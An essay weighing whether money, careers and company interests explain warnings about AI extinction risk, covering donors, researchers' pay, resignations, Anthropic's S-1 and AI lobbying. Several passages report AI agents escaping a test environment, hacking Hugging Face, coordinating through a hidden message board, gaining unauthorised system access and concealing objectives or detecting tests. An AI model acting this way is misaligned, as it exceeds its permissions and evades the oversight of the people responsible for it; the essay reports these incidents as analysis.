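The medical reviewers' ratios can't simply be applied to research on AGI. A drug company makes money when a trial favours its drug, but Open Philanthropy earns nothing if AGI turns out to be dangerous. It may want its judgement confirmed, but that is probably a weaker motive than billions in sales. The reviewers could also compare hundreds of sponsored trials with independent ones that asked similar questions. Few people study extinction from AI without money from worried donors or AI companies, and nobody can run a trial to see who is right.

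The comparison with drug research probably applies best to the gap between results and conclusions. A funded researcher may correctly count how often an AI agent cheats on a test and still exaggerate what this implies about human extinction. One could check for this by giving other experts the results, without the conclusions or the funder's name, and asking what they would conclude. However, the closest parallel to a drug company is an AI company that pays for tests of its own product, and in that case the bias would favour findings of safety.

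### When donors own AI shares

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, including Redwood Research. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI systems. They found that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Redwood could afford such work because of a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which had also helped start the group.

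Berger, whom Smith interviewed, thinks philanthropy is a natural source of money for this kind of work, because governments move slowly and one wouldn't necessarily want the companies to regulate themselves. So far his foundation's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, which gives it some distance from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the next wave will come from shares in those two companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and that other employees have promised shares that could be worth billions, which the company will match. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the founders, the employees and the OpenAI Foundation had about $370 billion to give away. If they gave a tenth of it each year:

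$370 billion × 0.10 = $37 billion a year

If the shares lost half their value, that figure would fall to $18.5 billion. If they doubled and donors gave away 13.5% a year, it would rise to about $100 billion, the upper figure that Ransohoff mentions. Most of the money would go to causes other than AI safety. But TNW points out that the budget for checking AI companies could shrink when their shares fell, which might be when checking was most needed, for instance after a serious accident. FTX showed how quickly a fund can vanish when its money depends on one company. Donors could reduce this danger by selling some shares early and investing the money elsewhere.

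Selling early would also help with a subtler conflict of interest. A donor who holds Anthropic shares has less to give if an investigator finds something that frightens Anthropic's investors. Promising the shares to charity doesn't entirely remove this conflict, since a generous donor may want the price to stay high for the sake of the causes that depend on it. Investigators might then soften their findings to protect future grants, without anyone asking them to. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and it has been looking for a wider range of donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and herself. Coefficient Giving also says that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. However, a wider range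 of donors won't protect grantees much if most of the new donors own shares in the same two companies.

Some of these future donors have already acted against their financial interest. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), an article hostile to the movement. Both companies planned to go public within about a year, and a slowdown could have made the employees' shares worth much less.

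## Paid careers in research and writing

Donors' money reaches most people in the field as a salary or a fellowship. Someone who earns a living from AGI risk has a reason to keep believing in it, and so does someone who sells books about it. They would have the same reason if taxpayers paid the salaries, so this explanation doesn't depend on what donors want. But it assumes that being paid influences what people believe. If people were already worried when they took these jobs, their pay doesn't explain why they worry.

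### Andreessen's charge

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is the best-known version of the charge. He borrows economists' distinction between the Baptists and the bootleggers of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal drink. He counts sincere believers in existential risk from AI as Baptists, and company heads who would gain from regulation as bootleggers. But he says some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, and writes of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers that "they are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

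The essay runs to almost 7,000 words, according to Fortune (2023), but only a few sentences deal with careers, and Andreessen doesn't set out the steps. The argument seems to be:

1. These people's salaries and grants depend on AI seeming dangerous.
2. People tend to say, and often come to believe, whatever their income depends on.
3. So they would warn of danger whether or not it was real.
4. So their warnings are no evidence of danger.

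The first step is mistaken because people can be paid to study a danger without being paid to find one. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gives as examples of people "paid to attack AI". It led to a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford. They had studied AI's benefits and dangers, and reported many benefits and some causes for concern.

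The second step is reasonable, but it doesn't support the third. Medical reviewers have found bias in industry-sponsored studies. That is a good reason to discount such studies somewhat, but a doctor who ignored them all would throw away a lot of sound evidence.

AI safety researchers also have the best job prospects if people believe that the danger is serious and that more research would reduce it. If there were no danger, or if research couldn't help, nobody would need them. Career incentives therefore explain moderate alarm better than despair, and they are a poor explanation for MIRI's turn from research to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

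Andreessen has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in AI companies. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, replied that his optimism helps to raise their value. Andreessen accepts that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on what anyone earns. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being alive, so AI doesn't have to be alive to do harm.

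### How people enter the field

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, examines how people come to work on AI safety. Ahmed says in an interview on the Overthink podcast, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund and asking who did this kind of work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography (research based on close observation of a group) that included observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

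Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities:

- Web forums and career advice, through which people meet the arguments and then find the jobs.
- Forecasting, which turns expectations about AGI into dates and probabilities.
- Research papers on AI safety, many of which appear on forums without peer review.
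- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions.

The study opens with an imagined computer science student who wants to build technology ethically. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job at a technology company, where she builds language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Ahmed says in the interview that the real recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, philosophy or physics, and that they read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord.

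The imagined student is worried before anyone pays her. If she is typical, most salaries go to people who are already convinced, and reading groups persuade more people than employers do. Her pay could still stop her from changing her mind later. By then her colleagues and many of her friends share the belief, so she could lose friends as well as a job by giving it up. Ahmed's team studied the places where the community gathers, so we can't learn much from their work about people who read the same books and then did something else.

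### Jobs and pay

Few people have such careers, although the number is growing quickly. One tally found the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in AI safety in 2022. A 2025 update found about 1,100, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The compiler made educated guesses based on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A reader noticed that the figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be one and a half to two times as high. Even so, the field is tiny. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By comparison, Britain alone had about 690,000 green jobs in 2023.

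Many more people want these jobs than have them. The usual way in is a research fellowship, and an April 2026 survey of the job market projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one that year, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Someone who has spent two years getting into the field has a strong motive not to conclude that the danger is exaggerated. Hardly anyone was in that position in 2005, so Andreessen's charge has become more plausible as the field has grown.

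Building AI pays far better than most work on its dangers. Epoch AI, a research group, gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for a researcher at a leading laboratory and over $30 million for a superstar. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) links the highest offers to an investment boom in which Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025. Nobody seems to publish reliable pay figures for safety staff alone, but those inside the laboratories probably earn about as much as their colleagues, and those outside probably earn much less. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

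The charge that people believe in AGI risk because they are paid to work on it depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If a non-profit pays $200,000 a year, a machine learning engineer who could earn $1 million at a laboratory gives up $800,000 a year by joining the non-profit. A philosopher whose alternative is a $50,000 research post gains $150,000. The philosopher therefore has a financial reason to believe in the danger, while the engineer has one to doubt it. The charge is probably strongest for people who recruit and organise for the field, because much of what they know would be worth little in other jobs.

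Some people who fear AGI have made the same charge in reverse. After three people left one organisation to launch an AI startup, casebash, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that "dollar signs" can distort someone's reasoning without their noticing. He admitted that he could not know whether this had happened. He also suggested that organisations which forecast or evaluate AI should be more careful about whom they hire.

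Many technical jobs in AI safety would also remain if the argument about extinction proved wrong. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned their worries into five research problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A company that sells AI agents needs to fix that whether or not its leaders believe in superintelligence.

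### Taylor's essay on timelines

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, made a related charge in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). She argued that the need for money pushes timelines, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive, towards early dates, because a project that may succeed soon attracts more funding. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union but fell far short of that goal.

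Fear of a rival can raise money in the same way. In 1982 Japan began an ambitious AI project that alarmed American computer scientists. The project fell far short of its goals, and some of these scientists later said in private that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government support. The claim that careful people must build AGI before careless ones do reminded Taylor of this episode.

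Taylor was also troubled by secrecy. One AI organisation expected AGI within about twenty years but withheld many of its reasons, saying they might help someone build it sooner, so outsiders couldn't check the forecast. She thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than lying.

One reader objected that he could imagine an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. Another pointed out that AI researchers remembered how funding had dried up after earlier periods of hype, so they regarded distant forecasts as more respectable. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all said that AGI was far away. A third reader thought Taylor had not been critical enough of non-profits. He wrote that universities and think tanks sell advice, so they benefit from saying that a new technology offers great opportunities and great risks.

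Taylor's essay has aged badly as a guide to AI, though her account of the incentives may well be right. About six years later, a participant in the discussion wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's economic impact, and that the "boosters" had been right about its direction whatever their incentives. Taylor had also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, as evidence of how widespread the distortion was. The ten years end in 2029, and the forecast no longer looks foolish.

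### Recruiters and arguments

Recruiters for AI safety succeed when people join, even for bad reasons. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drafted in December 2022, raised the concern that this encouraged recruiters to use persuasive but flawed arguments. For instance, they might quote a survey in which researchers gave a worrying chance of catastrophe but leave out how widely the answers varied. Students in reading groups might skim the texts, defer to the organiser and accept a conclusion they couldn't defend. The essay cited Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who accepts that the problem is important, as saying that few people could give him an argument for working on it that wasn't obviously flawed.

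The essay's criticism is more specific than Andreessen's and easier to act on. It recommended that organisers invite disagreement, check whether members could argue both sides and stop holding conversations meant to persuade. It also considered the reply that people can do useful work without understanding why the problem matters. That may be true of a software tester, but a researcher who misunderstands the danger is likely to work on the wrong solution.

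The essay's existence is slight evidence against the charge, since its writer belonged to the movement and wanted it to recruit well. But a student who joined for a bad reason and found a job she likes has little incentive to look for a better reason.

### Research outside the universities

Academic review should catch some of these errors, but much of the field works outside it. Transformer describes how researchers built a separate system of fellowships, institutes and forums where young people can train, find funding and publish. Many people in this system live with, date and work for one another. The Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion takes place, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify.

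People whose careers depend on the danger may be slow to notice that a result is weaker than it looks when they also judge the research. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language studies of fifty years ago. Scientists who hoped apes could talk had read too much into the animals' signing. These critics think most safety researchers are sincerely concerned and therefore likely to over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. The critics also take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

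The defence is partly that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Researchers throughout machine learning now post their work before anyone has reviewed it, so the safety community isn't unusual in doing so. Its forums can quickly provide detailed criticism that would take months to get from a journal.

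Academic publishing is also subject to financial pressure. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the introduction to the special journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, argues that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. A safety researcher who moved her work to those publications might still face reviewers with a stake in her conclusions.

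Some of the reasons researchers give for not publishing in the usual venues are less impressive. Some told David Krueger, an AI professor who works on existential risk, that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers and that they were too busy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers share their materials publicly, document their claims and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check the work wherever it appeared.

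Transformer is itself a small test of the charge. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, yet it published a long criticism of the field that covered the donor's close ties to the people the donor pays.

### Authors and the book market

An author depends on readers and publishers rather than an employer. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with a university press in 2014, under the cautious subtitle *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two sceptical books came out the same year. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that companies are selling the public a false picture of what AI can do. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker attacks the futures that technology billionaires promise and the fears of superintelligence that accompany them.

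All three of the 2025 titles are blunter than Bostrom's. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but their title omits the condition about methods, which would be hard to fit on a cover. The word "con" likewise makes little allowance for products that work. Confidence probably sells better on both sides, since a reader choosing between books has little reason to pick one that promises moderate uncertainty. A book about extinction appeals to readers by telling them that their lives are at stake, while a debunking book lets them see through powerful people who hoped to fool them.

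Sceptics can also build careers on AGI. Bender and Hanna read a long blog post full of AI hype and decided to mock it in a livestream. It ran to several sessions and became a regular podcast, which led to a book. They would have much less to write about if nobody made extravagant claims about AI, so anyone who accepts Andreessen's reasoning would have to discount their book as well as Yudkowsky's.

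Book sales are a poor explanation of why any of these writers hold their views. Suppose a book with two authors sells 100,000 copies, far more than most books do, and earns them $3 a copy:

100,000 × $3 ÷ 2 = $150,000 each

Epoch AI estimates that a researcher at a leading laboratory earns that amount in less than two months. Yudkowsky had also been warning about superintelligence for more than twenty years, mostly in free writing, and his 2022 posts were at least as bleak as the book. An author may also gain fame and speaking fees, which could make it embarrassing to recant. One could check whether the market had changed what an author said by comparing their book with their earlier unpaid writing.

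### People who gave up money or posts

If salaries sustain the belief in AGI risk, people should worry less after they leave their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result, which by his account made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. After leaving, he told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to building AGI and wasn't ready for the consequences.

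Kokotajlo still earns his living from AGI risk, however, because he went on to lead the AI Futures Project. But he was ready to lose the shares about a year before *AI 2027* made him widely known, and a forecasting non-profit was an unlikely way to recover that much money. This weakens the cynical explanation that he gave up one income to gain another.

David Robinson, a more recent case, left OpenAI after three and a half years in which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* that October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)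 quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. He also told NPR that the culture was broken, according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson's case is a weaker test than Kokotajlo's. The reports don't say what he gave up, and after so long at OpenAI he might own enough shares to leave comfortably. He also objects to carelessness, which would be a fair complaint even if extinction were impossible. Still, "paid to be doomers" doesn't describe him well. OpenAI paid him to write the documents that accompanied its products, and he expressed alarm publicly after the salary stopped. The same is true of Coxon, who left Anthropic shortly before him.

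Safety jobs at OpenAI haven't been very secure, either. Someone who wanted a steady income from AGI could have found a more secure job there working on the products. The Next Web lists several safety teams that the company broke up. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power, and the next year it dissolved the team after both leaders left. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

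### People who warn and stay

Many researchers who worry about the risk still work at the laboratories. Hubinger, for example, published his estimate of the risk of extinction while Anthropic was paying him. Andreessen explains why people build AI and warn about it by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". He advises readers to watch what such people do. Researchers who call their own work dangerous do imply that it is important.

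Yet being paid by a laboratory mostly discourages people from warning the public. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company said that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

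A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction can have a coherent reason to stay at a company that builds it. She may think that the company would build the same systems without her, and that she can make them somewhat safer. Her very large salary gives her little reason to invent the danger, but a strong reason to overrate how much good she does by staying. An outsider could reasonably take her estimate of the risk seriously but be much more doubtful when she says that her own employer is the right company to take that risk.

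Resignations also change what the remaining staff appear to think. Suppose 40 of the 100 people on a safety team consider their company reckless, and half of those 40 resign. Of the 80 who are left, 20 still think so:

20 ÷ 80 = 25%

A survey of the team would show concern falling from 40% to 25%, although nobody had changed their mind. The company could then truthfully report that three-quarters of its safety researchers didn't consider it reckless.

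## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve AI companies

A former OpenAI employee has described the company's lawyers and press officers searching research papers for unflattering implications. If they do, the company presumably thinks alarm is bad for business. Many critics, however, think AI companies gain from talk of extinction, and they often give three reasons together: warning that a product could end the world advertises how powerful it is, encourages governments to pass rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't, and draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and strain on electricity supplies.

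Each of these claims is about a different audience, so one could be right and the others wrong. Warnings work as advertising only if they attract customers or investors, they lead to rules only if legislators support them, and they distract only if voters, journalists or officials pay less attention to something else. The claims about rules and distraction also partly conflict, because a company that frightens legislators into regulating AI will probably attract more scrutiny of everything else it does. A warning can also benefit a company without anyone having planned it, so showing that a company gained doesn't show why its staff spoke.

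### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* set out the model that Andreessen later borrowed. Yandle, an economist, had joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that industries often want protection from competition, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while the public thinks the rule exists for everyone's good.

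His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers like because their legal competition disappears for a day.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers provide money. Bootleggers care about a rule's details, so they would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, which would take away their customers. Typical clues that they are involved are exemptions for existing firms and stricter limits for newcomers. For instance, a 1977 American law required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the law.

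His other main example is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect it closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own. Timber prices soared, and the company's profit for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million.

Weyerhaeuser's profits aren't evidence of whether the owl needed protecting. Similarly, a company could profit from a law against dangerous AI whether or not AI is dangerous. People who fear extinction have their own reason to look for bootleggers, since they could campaign for years and get a law that enriches a company without making anyone safer.

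### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he wrote, executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press and admitted their fear in private.

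Anthropic staff then publicly agreed with him. Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees of AI companies had made such claims before.

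Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His reason, according to Fortune (2026), was that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future.

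By 13 September, the posts had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Amodei had by then said he agreed with his former employee far more than he disagreed, but under his published plan Anthropic would still build more powerful systems. Altman and Elon Musk joined him in calling for the industry to slow down.

Coxon seems an unlikely promoter of AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of recklessness too, and a ban like the one Sanders wanted would have made his stake worth much less.

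### The critics' reading

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* magazine that October, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where these claims came from and assumed that the people who make a technology know best about it. Ball thinks the industry has spent years encouraging that assumption, by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand and by presenting technical progress as a law of nature. He adds that these men now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he objects to the framing rather than accusing Coxon or Hubinger of lying. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

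Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on extinction, which also depends on weapons, politics and how governments behave. But people inside the companies have evidence that others lack. Coxon told Axios, for example, that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it as they work. Axios's reporters had spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened. The reporters thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models, though they admitted that outsiders couldn't check such vague warnings. One can reasonably trust Coxon about what the models do and still treat his forecast as one opinion among many.

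In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), Natasha Lennard argues that, whatever the executives' beliefs or motives, warnings about extinction give them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools had begun to ban AI from classrooms. She also points out that the people who profit from AI are probably the same people who would profit from spending on AI safety. Since Lennard's argument doesn't depend on motives, it isn't rebutted by the fact that Coxon gave up shares. A rebuttal would have to show that people who hear warnings about extinction keep caring about data centres and classrooms.

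Bender often makes the advertising and distraction claims together. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC in May 2026 that the warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", and that the companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The two claims need different evidence, since a warning could impress investors without distracting anyone from the treatment of workers.

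### Whether warnings sell AI

The companies can't have invented the fear of superintelligence to advertise their products, because the fear is older than they are. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky had come to see superintelligence as dangerous by about 2002. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ball's view that the industry imposed the story is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's 2014 book, which Ball mentions.

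Although the fear of AI catastrophe is older than the AI companies, they may still use it now, just as toothpaste companies didn't invent tooth decay but have good reason to remind people of it. The comparison suits Anthropic particularly well, because it sells itself as the careful company in a dangerous business. JJ Lansing (2026) observes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that being loudly aware of the danger makes a company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Warnings are more plausible as advertising for a company's trustworthiness than for its technology's power, because a business that hires an AI agent may like to hear that the agent is brilliant, but not that nobody can fully control it.

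Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public provided an unusual test. An American company that does this must file an S-1, a document that lists the risks to investors' money. Shareholders can sue if it omits a serious risk, so the company's lawyers have a reason to include even remote ones. In September, two days after Coxon's posts, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it.

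Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 (about 15%) in the filing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta when it first sold shares. But length is a poor measure of alarm, since the next-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to a company that makes quantum computers, and much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computing power.

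In its S-1 filing, Anthropic tells investors that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, although it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also says its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how well it has aligned them. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

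Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who himself fears extinction from AI, thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("Concerns have been raised" by people inside and outside the company). Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the passage is far more alarming than other companies' filings but milder than what Anthropic's own people say. Hubinger estimates the risk at above 10%, and Amodei puts it between 10% and 25%.

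Anthropic mostly tried to sound like a normal company in the document it wrote for investors. If talk of extinction attracted them, the company would have had good reason to feature it prominently. The founders' letter to future shareholders comes closer to what the critics describe. The founders write that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. They present danger as a sign of power there, but don't mention deaths.

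The timing gives the critics a little more support, because they expected company heads to voice the most worry around fundraising, and Amodei endorsed Coxon's warning about six weeks before the filing. Lansing's explanation, less flattering than candour but less cynical than advertising, is that Amodei could hardly deny the danger in public when Anthropic already had a draft S-1 on file that described it.

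Investors' reactions would be better evidence than any company's wording. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares had fallen during the week of warnings, which is some evidence that the warnings don't work as advertising. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, and share prices fall for many reasons. A cleaner test would be to give fund managers two descriptions of the same AI company, one with a warning about extinction and one without, and ask what they would pay for a stake.

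### What the companies said and what they paid for

Regulation can favour large companies because many of its costs are the same whatever a company's size. If a safety rule cost each AI developer $10 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half its revenue on complying. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures, and at that rate would cover the yearly cost with less than an hour and a half of revenue.

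The best evidence that AI companies wanted such rules is Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when he said that a government agency should license the most capable models. Yandle tells us to look for details like a licence, which keeps out anyone who can't get one. Altman also said that the rules should spare small start-ups, but a start-up would need the licence as soon as it became a serious rival.

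Anthropic's record on Californian law is harder to interpret. Lansing points out that in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, the bill on mass casualties and very large losses, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. After SB 1047 was amended, though, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and penalises them for breaking those procedures. Anthropic praised its exemption for start-ups and smaller companies. Yandle's bootleggers want the burden to fall on newcomers, so this counts against the claim. But Anthropic also said the law would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed, so the law would add almost nothing to its costs and might embarrass a careless competitor.

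According to WIRED, much of Silicon Valley fought the transparency laws in California and New York, and Anthropic has since begun to press states for tougher ones. In the 2026 elections, two networks of super PACs took opposing sides in this disagreement. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The table combines figures from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

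| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Amodei ($1 million) and Anthropic, which gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend them on elections |
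| Spending on Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The bootlegger model would predict Andreessen's opposition to regulation, because his firm invests in start-ups that licences and fixed costs would hurt. The Brockmans' money is harder to explain this way. If strict rules mainly protected the leading companies, the president of one would have little reason to pay to stop states from passing such rules. He may have thought that the rules would cost OpenAI more than its rivals, or that they were bad for the country. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October he had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, because the subject had become "so much of a distraction".

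Altman has called for licences and a slowdown, while OpenAI's president and investors have paid to keep regulation light. A company with leaders this divided isn't following a single plan to win favourable laws through fear. Its public statements are also a poor guide to which specific bills it will accept.

Anthropic's spending matches its statements more closely, but it too wants some control over the rules. Amodei has said that the company prefers a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that it supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly offering legislators a bill of its own. A company that drafts a bill can set the threshold for government action at a level it expects never to reach. According to Lansing, Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent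 risk of killing more than 50 people.

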